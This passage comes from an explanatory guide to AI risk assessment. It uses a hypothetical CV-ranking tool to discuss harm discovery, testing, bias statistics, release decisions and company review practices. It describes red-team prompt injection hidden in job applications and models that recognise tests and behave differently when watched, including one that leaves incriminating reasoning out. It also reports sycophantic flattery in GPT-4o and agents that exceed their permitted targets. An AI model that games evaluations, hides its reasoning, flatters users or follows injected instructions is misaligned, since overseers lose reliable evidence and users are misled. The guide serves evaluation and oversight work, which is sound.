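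This misuse was easy to foresee. Grok could edit a stranger's photo on a network where users could share the result immediately. Britain's Online Safety Act already covered the harm. Since March 2025, it has required social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, and the content they must keep from users includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. An entry on a risk list could have read: "Grok edits photos of real people on request. A user asks it to undress a woman in a photo she posted, and shares the result. She is humiliated and harassed, and copies keep circulating after X removes the user's post."

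Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) covers whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content. Unlike the ranking tool's assessment, this one was a legal duty, and it fell on the company that runs the network. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The case remains open, and Ofcom has not announced a finding on the risk assessment.

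X changed the product after the images had spread. It said in January that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Ofcom called the measures a "welcome development" but continued to investigate, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The measures may not have been enough, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok.

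The safeguard X promised also depends on local law. It protects X from prosecution everywhere, but women in countries that haven't banned such images suffer much the same humiliation without its protection. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI tools that produce such images.

### Finding more harms

Companies can do better than asking a few engineers to fill in a blank form, and researchers have tested several ways to help them list possible harms. Their studies measured different things. A method might produce a longer list, a list of more plausible and serious harms, or a safer product, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others.

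Some staff don't believe the exercise applies to them. Nahar and colleagues observed meetings at a technology organisation in 2023 and asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project. The data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". To address this, the researchers showed such people short stories about harm their own products could cause. A language model writes the stories from a description of the product. It pairs types of harm with groups of people, including groups the developer is likely to overlook, then rewrites the results to make them more surprising and concrete and picks the most severe. In one story, maintenance software detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift then breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

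To test the stories, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of this kind of work. They advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general, so as not to attract only enthusiasts. Each participant first listed harms from one of their own projects without any stories. For a second task, the researchers randomly gave them either the surprising stories or plainer AI-written ones of similar length.

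On the second task, people with the plainer stories spent 8.3 minutes on average and listed 1.3 harms. People with the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes and listed 2.3. They also listed 1.4 categories of harm that they hadn't listed in their first task, compared with 0.3 for the other group.

The study found longer and more varied lists, but it did not measure whether the additional harms were likely or serious. Everyone first did the task without stories, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable. Nine of 25 participants replied to a follow-up survey two months later. Six of the nine had read the surprising stories, and they described changes to their products such as stricter data labelling and recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had changed something may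 have been more likely to reply.

Govers and colleagues measured the quality of the entries. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, who brainstormed in teams about either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating kidney transplants. Half the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, group the notes on the board and find related incidents. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering, and who had not taken part in the brainstorming, then scored each entry.

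For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible (3.9 against 3.6 on a five-point scale) and more severe (3.6 against 3.3), but no more original. For the kidney system, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, and the AI-assisted teams' risks scored higher only on how specific they were to that product. The researchers think the assistant helped less where the task required specialist knowledge. There were only three teams on each side for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one team that listed unusually many risks could also account for much of the difference in counts.

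The participants mostly wanted to think of their own ideas first and turn to the AI when they got stuck. One said that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. After the workshops on a hypothetical chatbot, people who had used the AI assistant were less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. The researchers count this as a benefit, but it could be a problem in a risk assessment, because nobody had made the chatbot safer and the team's greater comfort was no reason to release it.

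Past incidents can reveal harms that a team would not think of. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new product. GPT-4o describes the product and every incident using the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of output. The system then adds points for each feature that matches, including 1.18 for technology, 1.06 for field and 0.49 for how people interact with the product. Similar wording in the two descriptions adds at most about 0.5. The system converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 and shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents, each with an AI-written scenario.

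For an email marketing product, the system recommended an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search based only on similar wording suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. Across 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o judged the system's choice to be more relevant 86.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent judge, because GPT-4o had also rated the examples from which the system learned what counts as relevant. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

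Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mainly graduate students and researchers, to draft a plan for assessing a product and then revise it after using the system. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. But the study had no control group, and no outsider rated the plans. Most people would probably prefer their second attempt after working on the same problem for an hour or two. The study measured how relevant the suggested incidents were and how participants felt about their plans, but not whether participants listed more or better harms, or whether any product changed.

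The vendor of the ranking tool can still use the parts of these methods that take little effort. The team should first write its own list, then ask a language model which groups of people the list leaves out, then read reports of a dozen past incidents involving hiring software. It should also invite a recruiter who has worked from a ranked list, because they will know how far down the list people read.

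## Testing the product and rating the risks

The vendor of the ranking tool now has a list of possible harms. Testing shows which of them happen and roughly how often. No single test covers the whole list, so the vendor has to pick a suitable test for each harm.

### What each kind of test can show

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, for comparing models under the same conditions. The vendor could use one to choose between two language models for the summaries. But a benchmark score rarely shows how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes results on difficult conversations that the company's existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI introduced this set because models were scoring close to the maximum on the older one, and it warns that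 the error rates do not represent average use.

Testing the product on past applications from the vendor's customers comes closer to ordinary use. The vendor runs the applications through the tool and counts, for example, how many summaries leave out a professional licence. A correct ranking is harder to define. If a "good candidate" means someone the employer hired in the past, the tool scores well by repeating old prejudices. It would be better to have two experienced recruiters rate a sample without seeing the tool's scores.

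In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the product fail. A tester might hide instructions in an application and keep rewording them until the application moves up the ranking. OpenAI tests its models with fixed sets of attacks and with attackers that adjust to each reply. Against the adaptive attackers, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series, and even a very robust model can eventually fail. When attackers hid instructions in outside material such as documents, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. Red teaming can't show how many applicants will try to cheat, but if 1,000 did and the ranking tool performed as well as Astra, about two would succeed, compared with 38 at the older rate.

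A user study tests what recruiters do with the output. The vendor could give 20 recruiters ten summaries each, plant an invented qualification in two of the ten, and count how many of the inventions they catch. Recruiters who know they are in a study probably check more carefully than usual, so they are likely to catch more than they would on a busy day at work.

In a limited live trial, a few employers use the tool on real vacancies for a short time. CEN-CENELEC notes that such testing can require participants' informed consent. A live trial is the best way to find out how far down the list recruiters read when they have other work to do, but it also exposes real applicants to a tool that nobody has cleared for release. A second recruiter should therefore read the applications the first one skipped, while there is still time to consider anyone the tool ranked too low.

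### The model and the product

The supplier of the vendor's language model provides test results, but they cover only the model. The ranking tool also includes software that extracts text from CVs, a separate scoring model, written instructions for the language model and a screen for recruiters. If the extraction software drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, and that column lists an accounting licence, the recruiter will read a summary that omits the licence. No test of the model would find this fault, because the model accurately summarises the text it receives.

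A model can also look riskier in testing than the product built on it. OpenAI runs many of its tests without the safeguards it uses in its own products, such as classifiers that detect harmful requests. The vendor should find out which of those safeguards come with the model it buys.

The difference grows as products combine more models and tools. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes newly released software that turns a company's written rules for an AI agent into repeatable tests. It also describes tools that examine the final result and each step leading to it. The vendor could do something similar on a small scale by saving the extracted text next to each summary. An engineer could then see whether the licence disappeared before or after the text reached the language model.

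### Comparing men and women

Suppose several employers try the tool on 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women. Recruiters shortlist 600 men (12%) and 450 women (9%).

- The ratio of the two rates is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.
- The gap is 12 − 9 = 3 percentage points. At the men's rate, another 150 women would have been on a shortlist.

Some of the gap could be chance, so the vendor calculates a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. With rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the usual approximation is:

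gap ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here the square root is about 0.61 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 points. Zero is well outside that range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

If the trial had only 200 men and 200 women, and recruiters shortlisted 24 men and 18 women, the rates would still be 12% and 9%, but the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points. The tool might slightly favour women or put them at a severe disadvantage. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" from this trial after learning almost nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the vendor would need about 1,600 applicants of each sex.

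The formula also treats applications as independent, which is not quite right, because shortlisting one person leaves fewer places for the others. Combining vacancies can mislead more seriously. If women applied more often for jobs with 400 applicants and men for jobs with 40, women would be shortlisted at a lower rate overall even if the tool treated everyone alike. The vendor should compare men and women within each vacancy before combining the results.

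Even a well-established gap between groups may come from recruiters' decisions rather than the tool, so the vendor should also compare where the tool ranked each group. Changing only the names on the applications would not rule out the tool as the cause, because a tool that marks applicants down for career breaks would pass that test and still disadvantage women.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC, which enforces US law on employment discrimination, set out the best-known test for such a gap, the *four-fifths rule*, in guidelines adopted with three other agencies (EEOC, 1978). If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes the group. The ratio of 0.75 in the larger trial is below 0.8, so it would count as evidence. The employer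 could still defend the tool by showing that it selects on grounds related to the job.

The EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools, *Select Issues* (2023), calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule can miss real differences. If recruiters had shortlisted 500 of the 5,000 women, the ratio would be 0.83 and the tool would pass, but the confidence interval for the gap, about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, would still exclude zero. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

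The rule also raises false alarms, especially in small samples. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated groups with no underlying difference, and the rule still often signalled adverse impact. In the trial with 200 of each sex, if the true rate were 10.5% for both, one sex's observed rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's more than 40% of the time.

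In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC suggests that employers ask a vendor whether it relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance. It warns that an employer could be liable even if the vendor wrongly assured it that the tool was fair. It adds that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that rejecting a less discriminatory one may create liability. The vendor should therefore compare groups' selection rates for every serious candidate version while it can still choose between them.

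The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

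The four-fifths rule has never been a pass mark in the EU. The AI Act contains no such figure, and a vendor who claims to meet the rule in a European sales brochure is citing a US enforcement guideline. The vendor can still use the ratio to decide when to investigate.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the vendor checks 300 summaries against the original applications and finds no invented qualifications. The true rate could still be about 1%, because a language model that invented a qualification in 1% of summaries would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of inventing none in 300. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 1%. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. At a 1% rate, 100,000 applications would produce 1,000 summaries with invented qualifications. The true number may be much lower, but the vendor can't rule out 1,000 from this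 test. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no invented qualifications.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 300 applications are a random sample of those the tool will handle.
- An error in one summary doesn't make an error in another more or less likely.
- The person checking catches every invention. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%.
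- Neither the language model nor its instructions change after the test.

The limit is also an average across all 300 applicants. If only 15 of them had foreign qualifications, the test can't rule out a rate of 18% for that group.

The same arithmetic applies to results from the largest AI companies. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but the true rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on how many attempts were made. With 30 attempts and no failures, it could be almost 10%. With 3,000, it could be only 0.1%. In a correction to the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

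Companies don't always publish the number of tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card omits the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations, which are facts a model makes up. An outsider cannot calculate a limit without that number.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption has become harder to defend because models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

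*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The researchers scored each record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The test record scored higher in 76% to 89% of random pairs of one test and one real record, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best within its family.

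Some of what looks like test recognition is a reaction to writing style, because every model was more inclined to classify a session as real if one of Anthropic's Claude models had produced it. More importantly, the researchers asked the models directly whether a session was a test. A model that can spot a test when asked may not check for one otherwise, and may not act differently if it does.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. These experiments are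 stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves.

A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it treats its actions there as having no consequences. OpenAI researchers point out that a model that reasons about how it will be graded can be wrong about what the grader wants.

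Developers now discuss the problem in their own safety documents. OpenAI's system card lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show (a model is aligned, roughly, if it does what its developers and users intend). According to the AI news site Transformer, Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned. Reading the model's reasoning may not show whether it is aligned either, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

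The most common response to models recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said it still judged the model safe, but called this an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some researchers also suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI has added monitoring after release for all uses in which Astra operates other software, which can catch problems the tests missed.

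Most of this research concerns refusals and deliberate misbehaviour, and it is unclear whether a language model would summarise a CV more carefully if the input looked like a test. As a simple precaution, the vendor should still test with real applications, used with the applicants' permission. It should replace personal details with plausible ones, not obvious placeholders such as "Jane Doe" of "Example University", and run the applications through the finished product with its normal instructions.

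### Rating the risks on a grid

With some results in hand, the vendor rates each risk. Many companies use a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and multiply the two scores. In this simplified version for the ranking tool, severity is the number of qualified applicants who lose the chance of an interview if the problem occurs:

| Chance of happening in a year | Under 10 people (1) | 10 to 99 people (2) | 100 or more people (3) |
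|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% to 50% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 10% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The grid can rank a risk above another that has a larger expected harm. Suppose there is a 12% chance that a faulty update garbles scanned CVs and 110 applicants lose their chance at the job. There is also a 45% chance that the tool misreads foreign accounting qualifications, which would affect 90 people. The first risk scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the second scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the first ranks higher. But the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people affected, is 0.12 × 110, or about 13 people, for the scanned CVs and 0.45 × 90, or about 41 people, for the foreign qualifications.

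This happens because the grid treats 12% and 45% as the same likelihood but puts 90 and 110 people in different bands. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but wouldn't remove them. The cutoffs also make scores easy to manipulate, because a team that wants a lower score for the scanned CVs only has to estimate 99 people instead of 110.

Grids are still useful, because a team rarely has figures like 12% and 45%, and coarse ratings help it decide what to work on first. A grid also always ranks the extremes correctly, since a risk in the bottom left corner has an expected harm of less than one person and one in the top right has at least 50. For a vendor with forty entries and two engineers, it is well worth spending an afternoon to find the five most urgent entries. The grid is much less suitable for deciding whether the product is safe enough to release, because that decision might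 depend on the difference between a 4 and a 6. Once a test has produced actual counts, the vendor should use those instead.

Expected harm is also limited because it requires measuring every harm in the same unit. Nobody has a sensible way to say how many lost interviews are as bad as a hiring manager reading about someone's cancer treatment. The vendor should therefore rate privacy harms separately, as the European Commission's method for researchers does with each right.

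### Setting the limit before seeing the results

The vendor also needs acceptability criteria, and the two trials show why it should write them down first. Both trials found rates of 12% and 9%, but whether the tool passes depends on the rule:

| Rule | 5,000 of each sex | 200 of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is at most 5 points | Pass | Pass |
| The ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail | Fail |
| The gap is not statistically significant | Fail | Pass |
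| The whole 95% interval is below 5 points | Pass | Fail |

A vendor who chooses the rule after seeing the results can nearly always find a respectable-looking one that the tool passes. The third rule is particularly bad because a vendor can pass it by testing fewer people. Under the fourth, a vendor with a small sample fails until it collects more data. Five points is still a generous limit at these low rates.

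If the vendor compares 20 pairs of groups and the tool treats them all equally, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gap will look statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. The vendor could then easily dismiss a real gap as a fluke. The vendor should therefore decide before testing which groups to compare and how many applications to use, and commit to retesting any gap that looks significant on new data.

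The company should also keep a record of every test run. Fortune reported in 2026 that AI companies are known to repeat evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. If a ranking tool fails four times and passes on the fifth with slightly different settings, whoever decides on its release needs to see all five results.

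## Deciding on release and fixing what was found

In the larger trial of the ranking tool, recruiters shortlisted 12% of men and 9% of women, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from about 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose the vendor had written down beforehand that the whole interval must lie below two points. The tool fails this test, and the vendor has to decide what to do.

### Six possible responses

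The vendor can redesign the tool, add a safeguard, restrict how employers use it, warn them, accept the risk, or stop. Safety engineers generally prefer a redesign to a safeguard and a safeguard to a warning, because a warning works only if a busy person reads and follows it.

Before redesigning the tool, the vendor needs to know the cause of the gap. Suppose it compares the rankings and finds that women with career breaks account for most of the difference. It retrains the scoring model without employment dates and runs a second trial of the same size, in which recruiters shortlist 12% of men and 11.4% of women. The gap is now 0.6 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 1.9, so the tool narrowly passes. The vendor should then repeat its other tests, because the change may have caused new problems. Without dates, the tool might rank someone who last kept accounts in 1998 above someone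 who keeps them now. It might still detect career breaks from phrases such as "returning to work".

As a safeguard, the vendor could make recruiters read 20 applications picked at random from the 370 outside the top 30. A strong candidate whom the tool wrongly ranked 150th would still have only about a 5% chance (20 ÷ 370) of being read. The sample is more useful for monitoring, because if recruiters keep finding good candidates in it, something is wrong with the ranking.

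The vendor could restrict the tool by switching off the ranking and selling only the summaries. Restrictions work better when they are built into the software than when they are only written into a contract. For example, Microsoft built Copilot Cowork, an office agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. The vendor could similarly make its tool reject any CV that doesn't belong to an open vacancy, which would make it harder for managers to use the scores to choose whom to make redundant.

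The vendor could also warn employers about the trial results. A conscientious employer might then check its own shortlists, but applicants would never see the warning and could do little if they did.

Accepting a risk is reasonable when it falls within the criteria. To accept this one, the vendor would have to loosen the criteria after seeing the results, which writing them down was meant to prevent. If 100,000 women a year applied through the original tool, about 3,000 fewer would be shortlisted than if women were shortlisted at the same rate as men.

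If no remedy works, the vendor should not release the tool. Either way, the vendor should pause the live trial as soon as it finds the gap and, while the jobs are still open, ask the employers to read the applications they skipped.

### Who can block a release

A company can require someone's approval before each release, or it can let releases go ahead unless someone objects. When the reviewer is overworked, a product that needs approval waits, while one that only needs no objection ships without a proper review. Requiring approval is therefore safer for a product that affects who gets a job.

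The person who approves the release should understand the test results and should not earn a bonus for shipping on time. The product manager can choose how to fix a problem the assessment finds, but someone else should decide whether the fix is good enough. A senior manager may need the power to overrule that decision, and should have to do so in writing and under their name.

In a firm with 15 employees, the founder will probably make the final decision whatever the rules are. The firm could still let its outside reviewer, such as an employment lawyer, delay a release until the founder has answered each objection in writing. This wouldn't stop a determined founder from releasing the product, but it would create a document that a customer or a court might later read.

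The approver also has to look at the remaining risks together. A woman with a career break and a foreign qualification could be disadvantaged by both, even if the tool passed a separate test for each.

### What goes in the record

When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its own rules require the team to document the residual risk and the reason for going ahead. The same practice would suit the ranking tool. An entry for the shortlisting gap might look like this:

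| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Version 1: recruiters shortlisted 12% of men and 9% of women (interval 1.8 to 4.2 points) |
| Limit set before the trial | Whole interval below 2 points |
| Cause | The score marked applicants down for career breaks |
| Fix | Version 2: retrained without employment dates |
| Retest | 12% of men and 11.4% of women (interval −0.7 to 1.9 points) |
| Remaining risk | A gap of almost 2 points is still possible; too little data on applicants with disabilities |
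| Decision | Release for office jobs in the UK and Ireland, with a random sample of 20 unread applications per vacancy |
| Decided by | Name and date, with any objections and the replies to them |
| Reopen if | The language model or scoring model changes, the gap in any quarter exceeds 2 points, an applicant complains of discrimination, or 12 months pass |

The record should keep objections that the company overruled, because they show where to look first if something goes wrong.

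The last row matters because a release decision applies only to the product and circumstances that the company assessed. Reports from outsiders should prompt a new assessment, as should the planned changes that ISO/IEC lists. External researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and repaired it. Microsoft could investigate only because it had kept those logs, so the ranking tool's vendor should store enough data to find out whom a fault affected.

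### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft's September 2026 report describes how the company handles these decisions. A team answers a short set of factual questions about its product, and software then assigns the requirements that match the product's level of risk. The nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026 followed this process.

More than 450 cases also went to the Sensitive Uses review team. A product qualifies for this review if its use or foreseeable misuse could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems Microsoft built for a particular customer.

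One of the report's case studies covers MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's text-to-image model, launched in autumn 2025. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, and filtered related material out of the training data. They then tested the model with no other safeguards. It produced some harmful images, especially when testers worded their requests to get around its training. The team switched on filters for requests and images, tested again, and added more detectors for borderline cases.

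The final review covered only child safety and found that the model could draw children when nobody had asked for any, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". A filter that only checked requests for words such as "child" would miss this. The team made the safety system more sensitive, so it blocked more images, including some harmless ones. Microsoft accepted this because the potential harm was so serious.

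For the next version, MAI-Image-2, the team kept these safeguards and checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. It found very few potentially harmful ones, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and reports that the system blocked all sexualised content involving children. By the same calculation as for the invented qualifications, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% even if no such content appeared in 2,000 images. The case study shows that the team found a specific risk and chose a safeguard for a stated reason. But it doesn't show how often unrequested children appeared before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the change helped.

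The chapter on release doesn't say how many releases the reviewers changed, delayed or refused. The figure of 2,500 reviews doesn't show how many found a serious fault. The case studies show that at least some products changed, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish. The team behind a customer service agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if the agent misses its quality targets, but the report doesn't say whether that has ever happened.

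A count of refusals alone could mislead, because teams may drop a bad idea before submitting it or fix it during the review. Publishing the share of reviews that required changes, and how serious the problems were, would be more informative.

### What developers choose to fix

Many risks never reach a formal release decision, because developers have already decided which ones are worth their time. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, each on a different product team. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, explained the order, and then described how their team had tried to reduce one risk.

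The developers mostly noticed risks that affected how well the product worked. Nineteen mentioned inaccuracy, which gets worse when an agent takes many steps and each error feeds into the next. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. They paid much less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, so they had to rely on their own judgement.

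Developers ranked a risk higher when it threatened the product's success. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 those that would put users off, and 11 those that could break the law or a regulation. Some also prioritized risks that nobody knew how to fix, and ranked a risk lower if the remedy looked easy.

Developers gave several reasons for leaving risks alone:

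- 22 mentioned the engineering work needed to build and maintain safeguards.
- 15 said that the risk came from another team's component or fell outside their own responsibilities.
- 12 said that safeguards could make the agent less useful.
- 10 pointed to competing business priorities, and 9 to a lack of time.

One developer considered regulatory concerns the organisation's problem, saying "I'm the tech guy". Another had put a disclaimer on the product and called the disclaimer "a crappy solution". Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were themselves inconsistent, often because the safeguard was a second language model checking the first.

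These numbers count the people who raised each point in conversation, so they don't show that engineering cost matters more than twice as much as time. The developers Lee and colleagues interviewed all worked for one company and already had experience dealing with risks, so they may have been more alert to risks than most.

If the ranking tool's developers think the same way, they will fix the summaries before the shortlisting gap. Recruiters are the customers, and they will complain about a summary that invents a qualification. The women the tool ranks too low aren't customers and probably won't know. Fixing the gap could also make the product look worse if the vendor measures accuracy by how well the score predicts past hiring decisions. A written limit on the gap, and a named person responsible for meeting it, would make the fix harder to postpone.

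### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has changed who makes many of these decisions. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk.

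Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to Allyn and Bond. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

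Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits the automated ones. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, then told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

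Sherman's description fits routine questions well. If a rule requires a product to delete certain data after a set time, software can probably check that more reliably than a tired reviewer. Recognising a project that only looks routine is harder. A product team that hasn't thought of a misuse won't mention it in the questionnaire, so the software may have nothing to flag.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. AI would now review low-risk updates. People would audit the results afterwards and continue to review high-risk or novel products themselves. Michel Protti, the executive responsible, told staff that the more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

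Meta has since extended the system. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes software that fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and checks for problems while engineers are still writing code. Problems caught that early are easier to fix. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy. Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year, including privacy reviews required by a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Protti writes that the results are "dramatically better" but gives no figures. Meta could support the claim by having experts review a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the AI's answer, and publishing how often they disagreed with it.

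### When internal review failed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

The update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

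Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, its term for this flattery, even though its written rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and now says this was "the wrong call".

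The user trial was particularly weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery, so users may have approved because of the fault. The vendor of the ranking tool could make the same mistake by relying on recruiters' satisfaction, since recruiters may like the tool because it saves them from reading 370 applications.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

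OpenAI then changed its release process. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, but now committed to treating such problems, and faults in the model's personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user data looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

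Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025. The rulebook, which ran to more than 200 pages, also let the chatbots produce false medical information and write arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

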